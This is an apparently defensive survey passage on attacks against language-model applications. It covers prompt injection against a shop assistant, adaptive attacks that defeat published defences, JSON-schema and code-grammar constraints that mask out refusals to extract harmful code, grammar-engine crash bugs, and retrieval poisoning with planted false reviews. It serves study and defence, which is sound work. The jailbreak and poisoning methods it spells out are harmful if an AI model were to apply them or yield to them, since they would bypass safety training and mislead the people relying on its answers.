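Suppose the shop lets the assistant refund up to £100 by itself, and the customer with the £34 kettle asks for her money back. If a planted review orders a refund of £250, the order conflicts with the shop's limit, so the rule discards it. An order to refund £90 conflicts with neither the limit nor the customer's request, because she has not named a figure. Taken literally, the rule lets that order stand unless the shop has also written that a refund may not exceed the price paid. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile. A ranking settles conflicts between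 sources, but the developer still has to decide which sources may give orders.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, to resist attacks written by a second model. The second model tried each attack on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and used the result to revise it, and GPT-5-Mini then trained on the outcome. Short programs graded the answers, so neither model could gain by fooling a language model judge. On a fixed internal set of prompt injections, the share that GPT-5-Mini resisted rose from 44 to 100 per cent.

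They then paid 127 people to attack the models. Those who succeeded against a target shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers could revise their attempts as often as they liked. In one condition, a second copy of the trained model checked each answer for violations of the ranking.

| Model under attack | Share of tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
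|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with the monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

Human attackers still succeeded in about one task in nine against a model with a perfect score on fixed injections. When Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate also climbed steadily. The tasks were simple conflicts, such as keeping a PIN secret from a user who wants it, so the shop cannot use the percentages to estimate how often a planted review would produce a false refund. Judges also liked the model's ordinary answers slightly less after the training, preferring them to an older OpenAI model's 66 per cent of the time, down from 71.

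Other work in 2026 extends the same approach. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a stronger automated attacker whose attacks go into later training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks of instructions and accounts for the severity of a violation during training.

This training makes a correct label more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that once a model has learned to give some roles more influence, an attacker gains more by getting text into one of them. It adds that training on ordinary chat records unintentionally has the same effect, because the replies in them almost always follow the system prompt. The forged user turns that Edelman and colleagues planted in tool results relied on this extra influence.

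### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is the largest test of published defences. They designed attacks for each of twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their automated methods all repeatedly propose text, observe how the system responds, and modify the attempts that work best. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

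Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Spotlighting let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's ready-made attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate against Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to resist injection, from 2 to 96 per cent. StruQ failed in every case tested, mostly against text that imitated a system prompt. Attacks got past three of the four guards more than 90 per cent of the time and past the fourth 71 per cent of the time.

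They describe testing a version of Spotlighting that marks text with delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Their result is therefore strong evidence against delimiters but weaker evidence against random datamarking or encoding.

Some of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's own task, and many did not look like attempts to override anything. Reminding the model of the user's task therefore did not help, and guards had trouble catching such text without also blocking innocent messages. David C similarly warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways.

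Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, when attacking a guard, access to its confidence scores. A real attacker would often have less, but anyone who can be a customer can still test an attack. Someone who wanted to plant a review on the shop's website could buy a kettle, ask the assistant about it, and see from the reply whether the review had worked.

The experiments show that these defences can still reduce an attacker's chances, though they offer no guarantee. Before its training, GPT-5-Mini gave an attacker a 1.5 per cent chance on each try. If attempts were independent, the attacker would need about 46 tries for an even chance of success. This rises to about 173 tries at the trained model's rate of 0.4 per cent, and about 350 with the monitor. A thief after a £34 refund may give up long before that, and David C points out that failed attempts can give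 an attacker away if the developer logs them. But 350 tries would be little effort for an attacker who wants a company's customer records.

How developers train a model also seems to matter. Nasr and colleagues observe that in image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks never gave lasting protection, while training against attacks optimised during training gave real protection. Guo and colleagues used the second approach, and persistent human attackers succeeded in 11.7 per cent of tasks. The earlier study used different models, tasks and attackers, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that an attack success rate above 90 per cent is not inevitable.

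### The confused deputy and the false CV

David C doubts that the problem has a cure, so he suggests describing it differently, as a case of what computer security calls a confused deputy. This is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. The model that scores CVs in his recruiting example fits this description well. A candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, but he can hide an instruction to approve him in his CV, in very small type that a person may not notice. The application extracts this text, and the model processes it like any other. If the model follows the instruction, the approval carries the recruiter's authority.

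Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whom it is acting for. A language model cannot check this reliably because its reply depends on all the text at once, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He uses this description to focus developers on how much damage a confused model could do, and so on limiting what it may do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use for a language model.

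Suppose the candidate replaces the hidden instruction with a claim, also hidden, that he has ten years' experience with a programming language he has never used. The job requires five years. The model compares the claim with the requirement and approves him.

The defences above would not prevent this even if they worked perfectly. The recruiter wanted the model to treat the CV as data and base its answer on it, and the model did so. ASIDE would rotate the false claim along with the rest of the CV, and the model would still use it. Ranking the sources would not help, because the claim does not conflict with anything the recruiter wrote. Chen and colleagues define a successful injection as one in which the model obeys a hidden instruction, so they would not count this case. A parameterised query has the same limit, since it will safely store a false address.

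The line between an order and a statement is also less clear in English than in SQL. A reviewer's claim that the shop always refunds double for this kettle is grammatically a statement, but it could change the ticket just as an order would. Conversely, a help page may tell customers to quote their order number, and the assistant ought to pass that instruction on. Hines and colleagues observe that a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when it comes from the user and an attack when it comes from a document. The words are the same, so a defence has to account for where they came from and what the user wanted.

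A model that never follows instructions in a document can still be misled by false facts planted there, because knowing where a claim came from doesn't establish that it is true. The recruiter could catch the candidate's lie by calling his last employer. The shop could catch an inflated refund by comparing the ticket with the order record, which lists the kettle at £34.

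## Output schemas and other parameters enforced by software

The shop can compare a ticket with the order record only after the model has finished generating it. A schema constrains every token of the ticket during generation, and the model cannot override it. Developers want this because a refund program that expects four named fields will fail if it receives a paragraph of prose. But a schema can also prevent the model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given, including a refusal, even when the prompt contains nothing hostile.

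### From a schema to a mask

Constrained decoding starts before the model generates anything. The software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every permitted reply. At each step it reads the reply so far, finds the matching place in the grammar, and lists the tokens that could come next. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, define this list in essentially the following way:

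$$V_t = \{\, v : \text{the reply so far, followed by } v, \text{ can still become a valid reply} \,\}$$

The software keeps the model's score for each token on the list and sets every other score to minus infinity:

$$z'_v = \begin{cases} z_v & \text{if } v \in V_t \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} $$

The software then converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. A masked token has a score of $-\infty$, and $e^{-\infty}$ is zero, so it can never appear. The probabilities of the other tokens increase so that they sum to 1. The software computes a new mask after each token. The mask normally also covers the token that ends a reply until every required field is in place.

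Masking does not change the relative probabilities of the tokens it allows. If "refund" was twice as likely as "replace" before the mask, it is still twice as likely afterwards.

The mask allows any token that can lead to a valid ending, however unlikely the model is to choose that ending. Suppose the model gives "refuse" a probability of 90 per cent, "refund" 2, "replace" 5 and "escalate" 3, and the shop's schema permits only the last three. Suppose also that the tokenizer splits "refuse" into "ref" and "use", and "refund" into "ref" and "und". The first token is "ref" 92 per cent of the time, and the mask allows it because it could begin "refund". The mask then removes "use", which leaves "und". The ticket therefore orders a refund 92 per cent of the time, although the model gave that word a probability of 2 per cent. If the software had renormalised over whole words, the figure would have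 been 20 per cent. Many tokenizers store common words whole, so this particular error may never happen, but longer values create more opportunities for it.

### Answers that the schema leaves out

Suppose the shop uses its assistant to label reviews, and one review says only that the parcel arrived on Tuesday. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.10, "negative" 0.05 and "cannot tell" 0.85. The developer's schema allows only the first two labels, so the software divides each by their sum:

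$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.05} \approx 0.67 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.05}{0.10+0.05} \approx 0.33$$

The program that counts the labels receives "positive" about two times in three. The JSON is valid but doesn't record that the model had put 85 per cent probability on abstaining. If the software always picks the most likely token, the program will count every such review as positive. The error comes from a developer forgetting to include an option in the schema, not from an attacker.

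Other enforced parameters change the same three numbers. A token bias, which some services offer, adds a fixed amount $b_v$ to the score of a chosen token before the software computes the probabilities. Top-*p* keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and discards the rest. The table treats each label as a single token.

| Setting | "positive" | "negative" | "cannot tell" |
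|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Schema without "cannot tell" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Bias of −5 on "cannot tell" | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Temperature of 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| Top-*p* of 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Schemas and strong negative biases are the most useful settings to an attacker who wants to suppress a refusal, because a schema can rule out the model's most likely token and a strong negative bias can nearly do so. Temperature changes the probabilities of tokens without ruling any out, and top-*p* rules out only less likely tokens. A bias is less precise than a schema because it affects a token anywhere in the reply, whereas a schema can forbid a word in one field and allow it in the next.

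Zhang and colleagues describe two earlier attacks, EnDec and JailMine, that changed token scores directly and required access to the model's internals. They argue that a grammar could produce similar effects through an ordinary API, but their experiments do not test this.

### Text that the schema puts into the reply

A schema also puts field names and fixed values into the reply, and the model continues from them as it would from a prefilled opening. Prefill attacks exploit the same tendency, but a grammar that enforces a schema can also block the model from switching to a refusal later in the reply.

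Zhang and colleagues studied how output schemas affect refusals in Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model. When they asked directly for something harmful, the model assigned nearly all its probability to refusing. A JSON format cut that probability by about half. When a schema forced text that pointed towards compliance, outright refusals disappeared from the likely next tokens, although harmless continuations remained probable. They connect this with earlier research which found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so a schema that determines those tokens bypasses much of the training's effect. This case study covered short sequences and mainly illustrates the mechanism.

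### Field names as instructions

The model is forced to output a schema's field names, which the developer may have chosen without much thought. Le tested how the wording of these names affected seven open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Math500, which is harder. Every reply had one field for reasoning and one for the answer.

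Le called the reasoning field either "steps" or a whole sentence telling the model to work step by step and show its reasoning. The sentence could appear in the schema that the software enforced, in the description of the schema in the prompt, in both, or in neither. The number, order and type of the fields stayed the same, as did the decoding software. These are some of the accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent:

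| Model | Neither | Enforced name only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57 | 89.76 | 88.93 | 91.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 13.65 | 23.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 |

Changing only the enforced name raised accuracy in five of the seven models and lowered it in two. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero for all seven changes. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest loss, 12 points, with an interval of about 9 to 15. On Math500, only two of the seven changes were distinguishable from zero, and both were losses, the larger being 17.8 points.

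In the condition that changed only the enforced name, the prompt described a field called "steps" while the mask forced the long sentence. That mismatch may explain part of Llama-3.2-3B's loss, since the model did best when the sentence appeared in both places. It can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt-only condition also had a mismatch, yet the model gained 3 points.

Le also derives a condition under which a better name is guaranteed to still help when the mask is applied. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mask shifts the distribution of possible values. The mask can change the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most $\sqrt{\mathcal{T}/2}$. If a name's advantage without the mask exceeds the sum of these limits for the two names, it is guaranteed to help with the mask too. The guarantee is loose. In the review example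 the mask removed 85 per cent of the probability, so $\mathcal{T} = -\ln 0.15 \approx 1.90$ and the limit is 0.97, which allows almost any change in score. Even if a mask removed only 2 per cent, the limit would be about 0.10, or ten percentage points.

This study shows that someone who can rename a field can change the answers without touching the prompt or the structure of the output, although it did not test an attack, since its wording was meant to help. A guard that inspects only the prompt would miss the change, as would a test that checks only whether the JSON is valid. But an attacker would have trouble predicting the result, because the same sentence helped Llama-3.2-1B and hurt Llama-3.2-3B.

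### Schemas that defeat safety training

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the schema to get around safety training. In their simpler attack, the prompt is harmless, but the schema makes the reply appear to have started complying with a harmful request, and the model then writes the rest.

They tested the attack on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with five standard collections of harmful requests, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. It succeeded 95.8 per cent of the time on average, but only 7.9 per cent when a guard model, Llama Guard 3, inspected the schema first. That is lower than the roughly 21 per cent success rate of the same requests sent as plain prompts. The comparison somewhat favours the guard, because the plain prompts had no schema for it to inspect.

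On Llama 3.1 8B, a defence called JBShield cut the success rates of five kinds of prompt attack to below 1 per cent, but it did not change the success rates of the schema attack. JBShield examines the prompt, which was harmless in this attack.

A variant that splits a request between the prompt and the schema, so that neither part looks harmful alone, still succeeded 75.8 per cent of the time on GPT-4o against a guard that examined both together.

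Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their findings in early 2025 but cannot see what either company has since changed in its systems. Their percentages therefore describe the versions they tested, and today's services may respond differently.

The study also tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that works inside the model, unlike an external guard. This training method diverts the model's internal activity when harmful content begins to form, even halfway through a reply. The study compared an ordinary Llama-3-8B with a version trained this way, using 50 harmful requests. The prompt attack was AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated method that searches for persuasive wording.

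| Attack | Success on the ordinary model | Success with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 82% | 6% |
| Schema alone | 84% | 32% |
| Prompt and schema together | 94% | 78% |

With Circuit Breakers in place, the prompt attack succeeded on 3 of the 50 requests, the schema attack on 16, and the combination on 39. If the two attacks succeeded independently, we would expect at least one to succeed on about 18 requests. The combination succeeded on more than twice as many, so each attack seems to make the other more effective.

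Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt's framing keeps the harmful pattern from forming inside the model, so Circuit Breakers has nothing to divert, while the schema keeps the reply going. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the replies. Part of the schema's advantage is mechanical, because the mask forbids the token that ends the reply until the structure is complete. A model trained to break off would normally generate that token, but while it is forbidden, the training can only make the answer worse.

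The defence had little effect on ordinary work. On three groups of harmless schemas, the share of valid replies changed by at most 2 percentage points, and on the hardest group it rose from 48 to 54 per cent. Each group had 50 schemas, so that rise is only three replies.

### A code grammar that leaves no room for a refusal

Auditing the schema works when a hostile schema looks hostile. Zhang, Lu and Li, a different team, found an attack in which the schema is completely ordinary. They call it CodeSpear. The user openly asks for malicious code, and the request carries a standard grammar for a programming language such as Python. An English apology isn't valid Python, so the mask removes it. In their notation, if $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of refusals in ordinary language and $\mathcal{L}(G)$ the set of replies that the grammar allows, then in general

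$$\mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{L}(G) = \varnothing.$$

A model could still refuse within the grammar by generating a program that does nothing. But safety training has mostly taught models to refuse in sentences, and little about what to do when the grammar doesn't allow sentences.

Zhang, Lu and Li tested ten models on two collections totaling 502 malicious coding requests. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful and, as a stricter test, whether the code did what the user had asked.

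| Models | Measure | No grammar | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five run locally | Harmful reply | 54.9% | 81.8% |
| Five run locally | Code matches the request | 36.6% | 54.6% |
| Five reached through an API | Harmful reply | 22.0% | 67.4% |
| Five reached through an API | Code matches the request | 11.0% | 36.6% |

The local models complied more than half the time without an attack, so the second group is better evidence. MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 20 to 86 per cent on one collection, and GPT-5 rose from 32 to 55. Llama3-8B rose only from 60 to 63 per cent, and on the other collection its share of code that matched the request fell from 34 to 27 per cent. Removing a refusal does not give a model the skill to write the program. People checked 100 of the judging model's judgements and agreed with 87 per cent on the first measure and 85 per cent on the second. This level of disagreement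 makes small differences unreliable but is unlikely to explain a gain of 45 points.

The schema is a normal description of Python, and the malicious request appears in plain words in the prompt. A competent prompt guard should therefore catch many of these requests. The experiments are not evidence against such a guard, because Zhang, Lu and Li leave out input filters. They do so because a company that releases a model's weights cannot make users run a filter, and because a filter adds delay to an API.

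A model that has only one safe answer loses its protection when the grammar excludes that answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini often responded to the grammar with a statement that does nothing, which is a sensible way to refuse in Python. When Zhang, Lu and Li tightened the grammar to exclude that statement, GPT-5's rate on the first collection rose from 55 to 70 per cent.

### Teaching a model to be safe in code

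More training in ordinary refusals is a poor remedy because masking preserves the relative odds of the replies it allows. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model chooses each whole reply at once, and that it refuses a malicious request in English 90 per cent of the time, generates harmless code 1 per cent of the time, and generates malicious code 9 per cent of the time. A code grammar removes the refusals, so 10 per cent of the replies are harmless code and 90 per cent are malicious. If further training raises refusals to 99 per cent and shrinks both kinds of code equally, to 0.1 and 0.9 per cent, the model generates malicious code a tenth as often in conversation, but still 90 per cent of the time under the grammar.

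CodeShield, the remedy that Zhang, Lu and Li propose, changes the odds between the two kinds of code. It uses direct preference optimisation, a training method that learns from pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. For a request $p$ with a better reply $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^+ \mid p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid p)}\right).$$

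Here $P_\theta$ is the model in training, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model in training shifts its odds towards the better reply, compared with the original.

Each malicious request is matched with five snippets of harmless code, and each snippet gives two training pairs. One pair ranks an English refusal above the harmless code, so the model still refuses normally when it can. The other ranks the harmless code above malicious code. The snippets are drawn at random from a public collection and have nothing to do with the request. Their structure varies so much that an attacker cannot exclude them all with a small change to the grammar. The 2,000 requests give 20,000 pairs, and Zhang, Lu and Li added 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve the model's skill.

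The paper compares CodeShield with a version that taught only English refusals. The rates are averages over the two collections, measured with the Python grammar enforced.

| Model | No extra training | English refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Training the models to refuse helped two of them, though far less than CodeShield did. It may have helped because the training also labeled malicious code as the worse reply, which would directly reduce such code.

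Zhang, Lu and Li then let another model revise the grammar for up to ten rounds to exclude any harmless code that appeared. The highest success rate was 12.6 per cent. This is encouraging, but the attacker could change only the grammar. Nasr and colleagues also searched for new wording in the adapted attacks that broke most published defences against hostile prompts, and nobody has reported such a search against CodeShield. The three models tested are also small. With CodeShield, the share of ordinary programming tasks solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6 to 66.9 per cent on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 53.7 to 46.9 per cent on Llama3-8B, but rose from 49.3 to 51.5 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B.

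The remedy suits code better than it would suit the kitchenware shop, because an unrelated program is useless but usually harmless. A random refund ticket would lead the shop to pay out money, send a kettle or use staff time. The safe answer for a ticket is "escalate", which the model can give only if the schema includes it.

### Who can supply a schema

A schema can be an attack channel when the person who writes it is not the party it harms. The shop's customers cannot use this channel, because they can type into the chat but cannot change the ticket's format. An attacker who could change it would already have a developer's control over the application. Zhang and colleagues' experiments start with the attacker in control of the schema and do not measure how often an outsider gains that control.

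In the simplest case, the attacker is an API customer, since anyone with an account can write both the prompt and the schema. A customer who uses them to get malicious code is both developer and attacker, and he defeats the provider's safety training. Both attacks on safety training described above fit this case, and both are jailbreaks. A hostile grammar adds less for someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because he could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Using a grammar still takes much less compute, since it requires no training.

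A supplier of outside tools has a more limited means of attack. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, strict mode makes the model's arguments conform to the tool's input schema. If the shop turns on strict mode for its order lookup and passes along the supplier's schema without reading it, the supplier decides which fields the model must fill in. If the supplier added a required field for the customer's home address, the model would have to put something in it before any lookup could run. If the address were in the prompt, the supplier would probably receive it. The supplier cannot use this schema to control the refund ticket, which has its own schema, but the forced arguments become part of the conversation and may influence what the model generates next. This risk follows from how strict mode works, but its size is unmeasured.

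In a multi-tenant service, many businesses share one application. Suppose the shop rents its assistant from a company that lets each client define the fields on its own tickets. A hostile client could use those fields to get harmful text from the model, and the model provider would see the requests coming from the company's account. The client could also damage the shared server.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that they left out Anthropic's models because its public API could not enforce a JSON Schema. Anthropic has since announced this feature as a public beta for two models, in *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform*, and now lists it as generally available. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) used it in February alongside the equivalents from OpenAI and Google. The attacks may still fail on Claude, because Anthropic's documentation says that a safety refusal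 takes precedence over the schema and that the grammar doesn't apply to the model's reasoning before the final answer. Neither team tested whether those two features would stop the attacks.

### Schemas that break the server

A schema is also input to the grammar engine that compiles it, an ordinary program that can have bugs. The published examples concern vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, and XGrammar, its default grammar engine.

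OSV's *vLLM Tool Schema allows DoS via Malformed pattern and type Fields*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in vLLM versions from 0.8.0 and before 0.9.0. vLLM did not check the `pattern` and `type` fields of a tool's schema before passing them to the engine. One malformed request crashed the worker process that ran the model, and everyone else using the server received errors until someone restarted the worker.

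Two related faults appeared in the same month. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-48942* (2025), an invalid JSON Schema could crash the vLLM server. OSV's *vLLM allows clients to crash the openai server with invalid regex* (2025) reports the same outcome from an invalid regular expression, which is a notation for describing patterns of characters. All three advisories point to the same code change as the fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48942* rates the JSON Schema fault as moderate because the crash is confined to the application and leaves the underlying system stable, though a shop whose assistant has stopped answering might consider it more serious.

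Even a well-formed schema can do damage. XGrammar caches compiled grammars in memory to avoid recompiling them. GitLab's *GHSA-hf3c-wxg2-49q9* (2025) explains that a user could send a stream of short requests, each with a different schema, and each would add an entry to the cache. This can exhaust the server's memory, according to Miggo's copy of the advisory. releasealert.dev, a site that collects release notices, lists a later, related vLLM fault, fixed in version 0.26.0, in which a badly behaved regular expression occupied a processor core and stalled structured output.

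All of these failures occur in the engine while it handles the schema. The model isn't involved, so neither safety training nor a guard on its output can help. These are ordinary denial-of-service bugs, and the usual fix is to check input and limit the resources it can consume.

Anthropic publishes such limits for its service. A request may contain at most 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type, and the service abandons compilation after 180 seconds. Anthropic explains that each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar's possible states. Twenty-four doublings would multiply that part by nearly 17 million.

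Limits on schemas also block legitimate uses. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models to extract data from 35 documents. When the schema was only text in the prompt, 51 per cent of the replies were valid. When the providers enforced it, the figure fell to 37 per cent, largely because they rejected some schemas outright. All three providers refused to compile the schema for CVs, which had produced 26 valid replies out of 42 as prompt text. GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements also fell, from 86.9 to 70.0 per cent, under a schema that OpenAI had accepted. Developers with these problems may drop enforcement and describe the format in the prompt instead. That prevents attacks through the mask, but the refund software then has to handle replies in any format.

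### Ownership, allow-lists and refusals that survive the mask

The shop's best protection is to write and control its own schemas. Its developers can store them with the rest of their code, review changes to them, and have the application select them by name, so that no customer, document or tool supplier contributes to them. For the order lookup, they can write a schema with only the two or three fields they are willing to send. They should also log the schema with each request, because otherwise an investigator who finds a strange ticket will have the prompt but not the rules that shaped the reply.

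The application can enforce this ownership with an allow-list, rejecting any schema that isn't on it. This works better than having a guard judge whether a schema looks dangerous, because the check depends on who approved the schema, not on what it appears to mean. An allow-list would stop the attack that splits a request between two channels, provided the attack needs an unapproved schema. It would not stop CodeSpear in a coding product, where the list legitimately includes the Python grammar, or fix an approved schema that lacks a "cannot tell" option.

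A company that lets clients define their own fields cannot approve every schema, but it can restrict what schemas contain. It might offer a fixed set of field types, limit the size and number of schemas, and forbid long passages of fixed text. It can also compile schemas in a separate process with a time limit, so that a crash does not stop the model. Privacy also matters because Anthropic keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours, separately from the messages and without the same protection for health records. It tells developers not to put patients' information in field names or permitted values.

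The provider has the hardest task, because its customers are entitled to send schemas it has never seen. It can inspect the schemas, which worked well against the simple attack. Zhang and colleagues also suggest warning signs that are easy to check, such as an unusual amount of fixed text or a schema that has little to do with the prompt. But a safety researcher's record of harmful questions and answers can look identical to the output of an attack. To tell them apart, the provider would need to know which words came from the schema and which the model chose. Zhang and colleagues propose tracking this for each token.

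They also propose refusal tokens that no schema can mask. If $r$ is such a token, the software would use the list

$$V'_t = V_t \cup \{r\}$$

at every step. In the review example, suppose $r$ had taken the 0.85 that the model gave to "cannot tell". The schema would still permit only "positive" and "negative", but the probabilities would remain 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85, and most of the time the software would receive a refusal in place of a guess.

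Zhang and colleagues only sketch this idea, and an unmaskable token helps only if the model gives it a high score. In their Phi-3.5-MoE study, forced text removed refusals from the likely tokens altogether. Developers would therefore have to train models to use the token partway through a JSON reply. Circuit Breakers already trains a model to react partway through a reply, so the two methods are worth testing together: an unmaskable token would let the model express that reaction, which the grammar currently prevents.

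The receiving software could also no longer rely on every reply fitting the schema, so it would have to handle those that don't. This is already true of Anthropic's service, where a refusal arrives with the same success code as a normal answer and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. The shop's refund software has to check that field before it looks for an amount to pay.

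## Documents planted in a retrieval store

The shop can write every schema itself, but its reviews have to come from customers, because customers trust reviews only when other customers wrote them. Anyone who posts a review can therefore add text to the shop's document store.

### Two conditions for a planted document

A planted document has to meet two conditions, which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The search must rank the document among the top *k* passages for the target question, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. If $R$ is the first event and $A$ the second, the chance of success is

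$$P(\text{success}) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R).$$

The formula assumes the model would never give the attacker's answer without the document, which is reasonable when that answer is unusual.

Suppose a dishonest buyer posts a review claiming that this kettle comes with a five-year refund guarantee, and the assistant fetches three passages for each question. A customer asks whether she can have her money back for a leaking kettle, and the search scores the nearest passages like this:

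| Passage | Writer | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Returns policy | Staff | 0.82 |
| Planted review | The attacker | 0.78 |
| Help page on kettles | Staff | 0.74 |
| Honest review of the kettle | Another buyer | 0.71 |

The planted review comes second and pushes the honest review out of the prompt. If a customer asks about a puddle under the base, the planted review might instead come fifth and have no effect. If it reaches the top three for 60 per cent of such questions, and the model then accepts the claim half the time, the attack succeeds for 30 per cent of them. Fetching five passages instead of three might include the planted review for 80 per cent of the questions, but the added honest text might reduce how often the model accepts the claim to 35 per cent. The attack would then succeed 28 per cent of the time, so changing *k* would help the shop very little.

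A planted text must be similar enough to the question to be retrieved, and it must also lead the model to the false answer. These two conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts. The first is a passage of about thirty words supporting the false answer, which a language model writes and the attacker tests to check that it produces that answer. The second makes the text resemble the question. An attacker who has the retrieval model can optimise this second part, and one who doesn't can repeat the question.

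### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections, containing 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million clean texts, with 100 target questions for each. They planted five texts per question, and the system fetched five passages. The version of the attack that needs no access to the retrieval model succeeded 88 to 99 per cent of the time on all eight language models tested, which are now old and include GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

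They also tested attacks that met only one of the conditions. The results below are for PaLM 2 and Natural Questions, the smallest collection.

| What the attacker plants | Planted texts that the search fetched | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Characters optimised for retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| Characters optimised to produce the answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
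| The false passage with the question | 96% | 97% |

The false passage alone did fairly well because it was on the right subject, so the search still found about half the copies. On HotpotQA, another of the collections, the search found 99 per cent of the copies and the attack never failed. Repeating the question therefore helps an attacker only when the search would otherwise miss the passage.

The size of the collection matters less than it seems to, because a planted text about one narrow question competes only with the few others on that subject. The number of planted texts matters more. Five of them filled nearly all five places in the prompt, leaving the model almost no clean evidence. When the system fetched 50 passages on HotpotQA, about nine tenths of them clean, the attack's success rate fell to 41 per cent. That is still high for an attacker who wrote about a tenth of the evidence,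 and the extra passages make every answer more expensive.

An agent that ran its own searches over several steps was less vulnerable, with attack success rates of 52 to 72 per cent. Rewording each question before the search reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97 to 87 per cent. Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because a language model had worded each planted text differently.

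The shop would have trouble noticing such an attack from its effect on other customers. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 unrelated questions, the planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3 per cent of them and changed none of the answers.

### A single document

An attacker may not be able to plant five documents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that outnumbering the honest passages is difficult and costly, and that each extra document makes detection more likely. They measure neither the cost nor the added risk, but they checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the top five retrieved, so five planted texts would be conspicuous.

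The CorruptRAG attack plants one document per question. The document states a false answer and describes the correct one as outdated, which exploits the model's tendency to favor recent information. The attacker must know the correct answer but can usually get it by asking the system beforehand.

With a single planted text, PoisonedRAG succeeded 52 to 69 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, depending on which of four OpenAI models wrote the answer. CorruptRAG succeeded 85 to 97 per cent of the time. The search found both kinds of text almost every time, so the difference came from how often the retrieved text led the model to give the attacker's answer. Fetching 30 passages instead of 5 hardly reduced CorruptRAG's success, because its document gives the model a reason to dismiss all the others.

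A large number of honest reviews therefore gives the shop little protection. Ten reviews may describe the thirty-day limit correctly, but an eleventh may claim that the rule changed last week, and the model has no way to check that claim.

### Planted orders and planted falsehoods

Planted instructions and planted falsehoods both have to get past the search, but different defences apply once they reach the prompt.

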